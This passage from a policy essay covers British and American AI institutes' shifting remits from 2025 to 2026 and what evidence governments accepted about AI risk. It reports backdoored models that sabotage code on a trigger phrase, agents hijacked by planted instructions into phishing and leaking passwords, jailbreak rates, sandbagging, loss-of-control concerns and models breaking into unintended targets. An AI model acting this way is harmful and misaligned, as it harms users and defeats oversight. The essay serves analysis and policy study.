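Meyer first reported that UK AISI no longer seemed to be concerned with "AI running amok". That was a reasonable reading of the press release, which mentioned weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse but not loss of control. After his article came out, Kyle said in his speech that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and must be avoided no matter what. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle repeated a warning from Bengio's 2025 research synthesis that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

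The institute's later work supports what he said. After the renaming, it published a research agenda that included alignment (making a model's aims match what people intend) and control (limiting the damage if they do not). In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside researchers. It also continued its tests of self-replication and sandbagging, both of which concern a model acting against its overseers with no criminal or foreign power involved.

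The institute also continued some societal research. Its December 2025 report included studies of emotional support and political information, which were not obviously about security and which the institute would have ended if it had interpreted its new name strictly. Discrimination was not among the report's main findings.

The institute's funding and staff did not shrink. Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, reported that it had more than a hundred technical experts. Kyle had told the Munich audience that Britain could not publicly discuss the results of its tests on foreign models, but would share them with allies. The institute later relaxed this restriction, and by July 2026 it was publishing scores for named Chinese models.

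### "Demonstrable risks"

The US institute's work began to change before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that NIST had rewritten its agreement with the institute's research partners, a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations. NIST no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" or "AI fairness" among the skills it expected of members, and it asked them to give priority to "reducing ideological bias". In the earlier agreement, NIST had encouraged research on models that discriminate by race, sex, age or wealth, and on ways to label AI-generated material.

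NIST was still interested in bias, but its concern was now political slant rather than unfair treatment of groups. The Trump administration believed American chatbots had acquired this slant from the left.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name three months later. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint does not seem to apply to US AISI, which had tested models by agreement and had no power to regulate or censor anyone.

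Lutnick's plans for testing were more conventional. CAISI would stay within NIST, make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. It would concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

A risk can be "demonstrable" in at least two senses, either because the harm has already happened or because a test can show that a model has the dangerous ability. Lutnick's examples fit only the second sense comfortably. In June 2025 nobody could point to a biological attack that a chatbot had made possible, so the evidence for that risk came from question sets, red-teaming and studies of novices.

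Under the first meaning, bias would have had a much better claim to be on the list, since investigators had documented biased software harming people in several countries. It also has a fair claim under the second. A tester can send a model a thousand job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count the results, which is much easier than estimating whether a model would help someone grow a virus.

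So the word "demonstrable" does not explain the choice of examples. All three involve abilities that a hostile person could use against the country and that American security agencies already deal with. The word may have been meant mainly as a contrast with the more speculative dangers that the old institute's critics disliked, above all loss of control.

But Lutnick did not rule out loss of control, since the words "such as" left his list open. CAISI was also to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in the AI systems of America's adversaries, a task close to the subject. A backdoor is a hidden weakness or instruction that somebody has planted. A model with one might, for example, write secure code until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then start writing code with security flaws.

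If testers caught a model quietly sabotaging a program, and a foreign government had trained it to do so, this would be a security problem and clearly within CAISI's remit. People used to call it a safety problem when a model picked up such behaviour by accident, as could happen in an American company's training. The testers may be unable to tell which has happened, because the sabotage looks the same either way, and they would need much the same methods to find it.

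The largest addition to CAISI's remit, separate from testing, was to "represent U.S. interests internationally" against what Lutnick considered burdensome foreign regulation and to help secure American dominance of international standards. CAISI would also be industry's main point of contact in the government. As an evaluator, it already needed the companies' goodwill, and it now also had to promote their interests abroad, presumably including against the EU's requirement to evaluate models.

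### The tests of DeepSeek

The White House gave CAISI more detailed tasks in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. The centre was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and to check foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence. It was also to assess whether Chinese models agreed with Communist Party talking points and, where appropriate, publish the results. In the same plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its general guidance on AI risk.

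The plan still proposed research on models themselves, much of which an earlier administration would have called AI safety. A programme led by the Pentagon's research agency, with CAISI's help, would study how models work internally, how to keep them under control and how to make them resistant to attack.

CAISI published its first large comparison on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) against four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Because DeepSeek publishes its weights, CAISI could run the DeepSeek models on its own machines without the company's permission, which it would have needed for a closed American model.

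| What CAISI measured | What NIST reported |
|---|---|
| Software engineering and hacking | the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, the best DeepSeek model |
| Cost | one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance |
| Hijacking of agents | agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow planted instructions |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, the American models with 8% |
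| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives |

In the hijacking tests, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads during a task, such as an email. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing messages, ran malicious software and gave away users' passwords. This result is probably the most useful for an ordinary company choosing a model, because the victims would be people using the agent honestly.

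The gap in the jailbreaking figures, 94% to 8%, is very useful to a business judging how the models behave as delivered. It is less useful to a government judging what terrorists can do with them, because terrorists could also train the refusals out of an open American model such as gpt-oss.

The political test reveals the most about the remit. It was a propensity evaluation that looked for bias. American testers were still deciding what counts as bias, but under a narrower and more political instruction about which bias to look for.

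CAISI had been told to support American industry, and it then published a comparison in which American models came out ahead on capability, cost and security. This does not make the numbers wrong, and a state can reasonably worry about a model that repeats a foreign government's propaganda to millions of users. But readers would have had more reason to trust the comparison if CAISI had published equally blunt reports on American models alone.

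### The executive order of June 2026

A year after CAISI got its name, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order set up a new way for the government to see models before release and gave the leading role to agencies other than CAISI.

The order directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop classified benchmarks for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides, after consulting others, which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". The order does not mention CAISI and names only its parent, NIST, as the body through which the commerce secretary gives advice.

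An American developer with an unfinished model that seems unusually good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model is covered. If it is, the developer can let officials examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to "trusted partners", which might be banks, hospitals or electricity companies. Those partners can then use the model to find and repair their own weaknesses before the public, including criminals, can use it.

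This design is sensible for giving defenders a head start, but less suited to deciding whether a model is fit for release. The order sets no condition that a model must meet and expressly rules out a compulsory licence. The 30 days are a maximum, so three would be enough. According to TechTarget, an earlier draft reportedly allowed 90.

The range of risks had also narrowed again. Biden's order had covered biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and evasion of human control. Lutnick's statement named cyber, biological and chemical risks. The benchmarks of 2026 deal only with hacking, so they would not cover a model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus but was poor at hacking.

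According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), the White House said the order differed from Biden's top-down approach because it worked "hand-in-hand with American industry". Don Beyer, a Democrat who co-chairs the congressional AI caucus, objected that companies still had freedom over what they released.

The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers refused to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also noted that the order came with no new money.

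However, companies may face more pressure to participate than the word "voluntary" suggests. TechTarget suggested that those with government contracts might be unofficially required to take part. The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities, a far stronger step than anything in the order. A developer that knew of this would have good reason to cooperate.

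Outside critics have attacked secrecy more than any other feature. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the public has no definition of a covered model, and that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. Outsiders cannot catch mistakes. The federation proposed that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

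There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since a developer can train a model on a published test and an enemy can learn from it which attacks worry the NSA most. The case for keeping the whole standard secret is much weaker, because a government could describe the level of skill that makes a model "covered", as UK AISI does for its apprentice and expert levels, without releasing any tasks.

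The government finished the details on 3 August, two days after the order's deadline. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that this was days after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their models' break-ins. The White House official did not immediately explain how the government would measure hacking ability or report the results. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished in September.

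Trump ordered the framework in June, before either company had disclosed a break-in, so the disclosures did not prompt it. The framework also does not address what went wrong in the break-ins. It assesses how well a model can hack, and a benchmark of hacking skill would not have predicted them. The break-ins were alarming because models already known to hack well had done so outside the test, against organisations nobody had meant them to attack.

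### A third name for the American institute

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order that made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

Leading companies signed an accord with the White House on the same day. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but the administration has not explained how it will check that they do it. A few days later, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force that also includes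 Vance and the treasury secretary, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

By then the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director had been hired and fired within days in April, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was running the centre as well as his own agency. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI systems had suddenly stopped appearing. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money and support.

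Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that three senior officials were to move there and answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier.

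Critics feared that officials so close to the president might soften findings that embarrassed the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. The critics' fear is difficult to test while the centre publishes nothing, because outsiders cannot tell whether a finding was softened or just not published.

The American change of 2025 was arguably mostly in name. The centre stayed in the same agency, kept its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and continued testing in hacking, biology and safeguards, the subjects of most of US AISI's published work. It and its British counterpart helped Anthropic strengthen its defences against jailbreaks. The president's plan still included research on controlling models. A presidential memorandum of June 2026, which the Congressional Research Service also describes, requires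 AI in national security agencies to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", properties that many safety researchers work on.

Even so, the evidence for a change of remit is stronger. The US centre's remit no longer included fairness, and it now included searching for foreign propaganda and defending American companies against foreign rules. The 2026 order then gave the main pre-release tests to the NSA. In November 2026, the American government was telling the public less about frontier models than it had two years before.

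### Britain and loss of control in late 2026

The British government took a different approach on 12 October, when it announced a set of measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Many were ordinary cyber defence. For example, two pilot projects had used frontier models to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems.

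Other measures concerned models that escape human oversight. Ministers said they would explore adding this risk to the rules around the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as hospitals and utilities. They also said they would look at how companies could report near misses as well as serious incidents, an area where California's law had proved weak. UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre were working out how to respond to an accident caused by AI agents. Such an accident might spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for.

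Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the measures in a speech that compared the moment to 1833, when Britain appointed four inspectors to enforce its factory laws. Earlier laws had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The comparison is awkward for the government because the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter a mill, while UK AISI had more than a hundred experts but no right to examine a model. Narayan could only tell the companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system".

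On 29 November the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks of AI in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, which he had published the next day. The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

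The main worry was AI that helps build its successors. *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), ai-monitor's German account of the letter, lists some of the figures. OpenAI's researchers each directed nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day they worked themselves, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI was leading 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The companies produced these figures themselves, so the institute still depended on what they chose to share.

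The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, was more cautious. It said that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It warned that models might improve faster than anyone could test them or develop safeguards, and that each generation of AI would have more influence over the next.

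Loss of control does not require a hostile actor. It is the third example in the table, a model that its own makers cannot direct, and it had become the main subject of the institute's advice to the prime minister. The British institute continued its work on loss of control under the new name, and that work grew.

Andy Burnham's response even brought back the old word. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027, with the aim of a "Manchester Compact" on the subject. He proposed four guardrails:

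- people can make AI do what they want, notice when it goes wrong and intervene;
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Bias is not among them, although the last guardrail is vague enough to include almost anything. The change of remit on bias has lasted. Ministers still cared about social harms, and Narayan spoke proudly of banning AI-made intimate images of women and girls, but that law covered a particular use of AI and gave UK AISI no reason to test models for discrimination.

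Burnham also set up and chaired a Cabinet committee on AI. The Budget had added £500 million for frontier testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, though the government did not say how much would go to the institute. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, which they could decline.

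## Which evidence governments accepted

By the end of 2026, the British government had set up a Cabinet committee and paid for more testing because of the evidence on loss of control, but it still could not make a company submit to a test. A government can accept evidence as a reason for one action but not for another.

If a small study suggests that a chatbot helps novices plan how to make a virus, a minister might accept it as a reason to pay for a larger study. A legislature might accept it as a reason to require every large developer to run such studies, or to publish the ones it runs. A regulator might accept it as a reason to keep that chatbot off the market.

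Paying for tests requires the least evidence, because uncertainty is itself a reason to test. If £100 million of testing had a 1% chance of preventing £20 billion of damage, it would prevent £200 million of damage on average. (The £100 million was the initial budget of Britain's taskforce, and the other figures are invented.) But this assumes that somebody will act on the results, because a test that could not change any decision would be a waste of money, however alarming its findings.

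Even companies that have done nothing wrong must spend money to comply with a legal duty, so lawmakers need evidence about a whole class of models before imposing one. To stop a model's release, a government needs evidence about that model strong enough to justify withholding its benefits from everyone.

### Six kinds of evidence

In this table, "tests" means that governments agreed to run tests of this kind or make sure someone else did. "Duty" means that a law requires companies to assess, disclose or report the matter. "Stop" means that a bad enough result is supposed to prevent a model's release.

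| Kind of evidence | Bletchley statement | Seoul commitments | EU Act and Code | SB 53 | UK institute since February 2025 | CAISI since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities useful for misuse | tests | stop | stop | duty | tests | tests |
| Autonomy and loss of control | tests, but not named | stop | stop | duty | tests | not named |
| Propensity | no | optional | duty | duty to report some deception | tests | tests, mainly of foreign models |
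| Discrimination and other present harms | tests, as "societal harms" | optional | duty, if the developer finds the risk systemic | no | some, but not bias | political slant, but not fairness |
| Incidents | no | no | duty | duty | planning, since 2026 | no |
| Forecasts | tests | used to set thresholds | duty to act on foreseeable risks | duty, if the risk is foreseeable | tests and advice | not a priority |

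The Seoul commitment to stop was only a promise by companies, and under the EU Code the developer is the first to judge whether its own result is bad enough to require stopping. No government test is publicly known to have stopped a release. The closest case is the Trump administration's demand that Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. If those abilities were the reason, evidence of misuse capability has come closer than any other kind to making a government stop a model.

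OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model tended to behave. No government is known to have accepted propensity evidence, meaning evidence of how a model tends to behave, as a reason to stop a model.

These texts give less space to incidents than to capabilities, but incidents led to the most forceful official action. After the Hugging Face break-in, California sued OpenAI and the European Commission sent formal demands for documents. No published test score had led to anything comparable. After an incident, officials can identify a victim and a date, and they don't have to argue about whether a test brought out a model's full capabilities.

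### Did evaluations persuade governments?

One explanation for the spread of testing is that evaluations persuaded governments by turning speculation into measurement. The argument has four steps:

1. Claims that AI could cause a catastrophe began as speculation.
2. Evaluations turned some of these claims into measurements.
3. Governments saw the measurements.
4. They adopted testing because of what they saw.

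The claim about measurement is right for abilities but less so for risk. UK AISI's scores on hacking tasks are much more informative than a warning that models might become good hackers. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the real world.

The timing is a bigger problem for the argument. When governments endorsed testing at Bletchley, the UK government was only just launching its institute, which still had to build an evaluation process. In June 2023 the responsible department employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). Governments backed testing before their own institutes had any evidence, in the hope that tests would provide it.

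The Frontier AI Taskforce, then 18 weeks old, prepared ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, societal harm, loss of human control and unpredictable progress for the first day of the Bletchley summit. A demonstration can prove that a model has an ability, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the model succeeds or how much it adds to what a search engine can do.

The demonstrations do not seem to have decided what governments worried about. The UK government had chosen to concentrate on misuse and loss of control before the demonstrations took place. Ministers later told the UK Parliament that delegates had found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The demonstrations had covered all three, as well as societal harm.

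Governments seem to have already known about tests by companies and private evaluators. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 and Claude, was a partner of the British taskforce, so British officials could ask it about that work. The July 2023 White House commitments also show that American officials knew what red-teaming was for.

The other reply is that later texts became more specific as test results came in. The evidence for this is mixed. Ministers in Seoul named the risks they considered severe several months before the British and American institutes published their joint tests. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by then and shared results privately, so unpublished findings may have influenced the ministers, but outsiders cannot check this.

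The EU Code supports the reply better. Its rules on elicitation and sandbagging address problems that evaluators had met in practice, and they would have been hard to write in early 2023. California also provides some support. Its working group found that the evidence had grown since Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and he then signed SB 53. But he may have signed it because it was a lighter law, not because the evidence had persuaded him.

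Test results influenced at least one government after it had committed to testing. Kyle (2025) told Chi Onwurah, the committee chair, that there had been a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He cited this trend in making the case for the renamed institute's work, but did not propose requiring companies to take its tests. Overall, evaluations probably did more to keep governments paying for tests, and to help lawmakers describe a good test, than to initially convince either group of the danger.

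### Do governments accept only security evidence?

A more cynical reading of the 2025 renamings is that governments accept evidence about AI only when it concerns security. Both institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Both also dropped unfair treatment from their current or planned work, but kept working on weapons and hacking.

The facts about bias are correct, but the conclusion follows only if ministers dropped bias because they found the evidence unconvincing. That is doubtful, because bias is one of the easier things to measure.

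In an invented example, a tester sends a model 10,000 job applications with men's names and the same 10,000 with women's names. The model recommends interviewing 62% of the men and 57% of the women. Even if the tester treats the two sets as unrelated samples, the margin of error on the five-point gap is only about 1.4 points:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38 / 10,000 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 10,000) ≈ 0.014

The same formula gives a margin of about 7.5 points for the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, though the formula is crude when only nine people succeed. That trial had 153 participants and took eight weeks. The person testing with job applications could halve their margin by sending four times as many applications, probably in an afternoon.

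The result would not show how many women had lost a job, just as a biology test does not show how many attacks will follow. Some bias is also harder to find. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) point out that developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the model may still associate that group with worse jobs or qualities. They warn that policy based only on existing evidence will neglect such problems because they are hard to study.

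Some people considered the evidence of discrimination weak. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford University centre, who called action on discrimination "a solution in search of a problem". If American officials agreed with him, weak evidence might explain part of their decision. It does not explain Britain's decision, since Kyle never said that the evidence was poor, only that other parts of his department were dealing with bias.

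In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that current AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control, although the systems were improving in relevant areas. The evidence for risks that depend on future abilities came from modelling what might happen, controlled experiments and theory. Yet the EU had already made loss of control one of its four compulsory risks, California had written it into SB 53, and Britain's institute had kept it on its agenda.

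The claim that governments accept only security evidence is false for Britain, the EU and California if "security" means protection from hostile people. Broadening the word to include loss of control, and any other danger serious enough to frighten a government, would reduce the claim to little more than saying that governments act on what frightens them. The narrower claim fits the American centre best, though even there Lutnick's list of risks was open-ended.

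### Other explanations

Governments may be testing what only a national government can test, but this theory explains only some of their choices. It would explain why their institutes concentrate on weapons and hacking, where officials know things that companies do not, and leave bias to ordinary regulators. It fits Kyle's letter and the leading role that Trump gave the NSA. It fits California's SB 53 poorly, because the law puts biological weapons ahead of discrimination, although the state has long experience of employment and consumer law and no army or foreign intelligence service. It also doesn't easily explain testing for loss of control, where companies and universities have the leading expertise.

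A second possible explanation is electoral politics. If it is right, remits should change after elections, whatever the tests find. American policy changed within two months of Trump's return to office. Carvao (2025) called the institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. But MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission" and credited support from both parties.

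Both can be right, since politics may have changed the language and the work on fairness without changing most technical tests. Party politics is a weaker explanation in Britain, where a Conservative government put bias in the institute's remit and a Labour government removed it, contrary to what most people would have guessed. The British focus on misuse and loss of control also predates both countries' elections.

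Britain and the United States largely ended up with what one would expect if industry got what it wanted: plenty of tests by agreement, few duties and almost no power to stop a release. California's legislators also dropped independent audits and cut the maximum fine after companies objected. The companies had access to the people making decisions. The UK government announced a partnership with Anthropic on economic growth in the same press release as the institute's new name. Rozen reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had visited the White House to discuss the details of its voluntary hacking tests the week before officials finished them.

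But companies did not always get their way. The EU kept its Code when Meta refused to sign, and Illinois passed the audit requirement that California had dropped. Industry preference also explains very little about which risks governments chose to test for. Seven leading companies had agreed in July 2023 to test for bias and discrimination, so a voluntary institute that tested for them too would hardly have threatened their business.

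Ease of testing may have influenced which tests governments chose within a subject, but it did not decide the subjects. If it had, governments would have preferred risks they could measure cheaply and repeatedly. Hacking fits that pattern, because a model either finds a hidden string or does not, and it is the only subject of the American benchmarks of 2026. But bias would also have been near the top of every list and loss of control near the bottom, and the record is almost the opposite.

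State mandates and politics explain which risks governments tested, especially what happened to bias, better than the companies' resistance and control of the models do. That resistance and control better explain why governments so rarely went beyond paying for tests.

### How much evidence should a government need?

Some people think governments accepted claims about AI risk before there was enough evidence. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should depart from existing rules only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI". Casper and colleagues quote both statements to disagree with them.

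Casado's standard has merit. Marginal risk is the danger AI adds to what people could already do with other tools, and a good uplift study measures it. A law against a danger that turns out to be small also does harm, and lawmakers may find it hard to repeal. But past harm shouldn't be the only evidence that counts, because a record without disasters is weak evidence about a disaster that requires conditions that haven't occurred yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers' neglect of warnings.

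Governments did not wait for demonstrated harm. If they had, they would have begun with discrimination, fraud and faked sexual images, and left biological weapons until last.

A more moderate group wants stronger evidence for policies that commit governments to more. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that "highly committal" measures should require strong evidence of the risks. All 17 also wrote a related article in *Science* with three others, two of whom had helped lead California's working group, according to the reference list of *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025). The working group counted experiments and simulations as evidence, so this position does not require waiting for people to die.

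Casper and colleagues complain that the 2024 article's four goals, such as a list of risks and a list of possible policies, were too vague for anyone to know when researchers had met them. They also note that five of its authors had business affiliations that the article did not list. The article's authors later added a general note that some affiliations were missing. Casper and colleagues mainly object that demanding more evidence can prevent governments from getting it.

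"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" separates two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as releasing a dangerous model. Process rules govern how the developer works, for instance by requiring it to assess risks and record the results. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a required nutrition label is a process rule. The paper argues that poor evidence can be a fair reason to delay substantive rules, but is a reason to introduce process rules sooner.

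Companies have a legal reason not to produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court. A developer that looks hard for a dangerous ability may therefore be worse off legally than one that never looked. A duty to test and keep records removes the advantage of not looking.

In February 2025, Casper and colleagues scored six countries and the EU on 15 process rules that would produce evidence. The EU fully met nine and partly met five. Britain and the United States each met one by having an institute, and the United States had also proposed parts of two others. California has since adopted several rules on the list, including published risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but it has not made outside assessment compulsory.

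This distinction explains Newsom's two decisions better than a change of mind about the danger does. He vetoed a bill that would have prohibited some releases and signed one, SB 53, that mostly requires disclosure. The two kinds of rule can overlap, though, because SB 53 makes a company keep its published promises. If a company has promised to withhold a dangerous model, the law can stop that model's release.

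Process rules can also take a lot of work to follow. Registering a model takes some paperwork, while a serious laboratory trial takes specialists weeks. The evidence is also of limited use to the public if the government keeps it secret, as it has with the NSA's benchmarks. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers from many countries asked policymakers for "transparency and evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" from frontier developers.

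Bengio and colleagues call the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma": AI changes faster than evidence about its effects accumulates. Governments risk entrenching a useless or harmful policy if they act early, and leaving people unprotected if they wait. Process rules reduce the problem because a mistaken reporting requirement does less harm than a mistaken ban. They don't remove it, because someone must still decide when the reported problems are serious enough to justify further action.

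The dilemma also suggests a kinder explanation for why bias was dropped. The 2025 edition of Bengio's report covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left them out to concentrate on frontier risks, where it described scientific understanding as thinnest, and to complement other work, including that of a United Nations panel. On this reasoning, an expert body can drop a subject because other people already understand it fairly well. The same defence would apply to the British institute if another team had taken over testing new models for discrimination before release, but Kyle did not name one that would.

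Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, object to the kind of evidence as well as the amount. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups have borrowed terms such as "safety" and "red-teaming" from engineering without keeping their stricter meanings.

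Engineers test whether a particular system is safe for a particular use. Regulators certify each aircraft design against requirements for its type, and there is no general test for vehicles. By this standard, a model's score on hacking puzzles is weak evidence that an army can rely on it to translate intercepted messages. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that armed forces have adopted such models for intelligence and targeting without adequate testing. If they are right, governments have been selective even about security, focusing more on what an enemy could do with a model than on how their own use of it could go wrong.

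They also want to set risk thresholds differently. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and society should decide, through its democratic institutions, how much of it to tolerate. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people.

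Engineers also grade safety systems by how often they fail. At the strictest of four levels, a system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed, and at the loosest, once in ten. xAI's limit of answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions would meet only the loosest level. The comparison is rough, because engineers did not design those levels for deliberate attacks.

Khlaaf and Myers West are less convincing when they dismiss dangerous capabilities as speculative and unverifiable. For hacking, that claim was already too strong when they published their paper in April 2025, and the break-ins of 2026 have made it harder to defend. Their complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable has held up much better. UK AISI has kept roughly to the role Starr gave experts, measuring what models can do and leaving that decision to others. But no elected body set an acceptable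 level of risk, so the developers did.

They concede that agreeing on such levels can take years or decades. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months. If that continued for ten years, the length would double 15 times, and models would go from completing tasks that take an expert an hour to completing tasks that take about 16 working years.

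Legislators could set a provisional limit much sooner, and California already has part of one in law. SB 53 specifies how much death, injury or damage counts as a catastrophe, but not how likely one must be before a company has to hold back its model.
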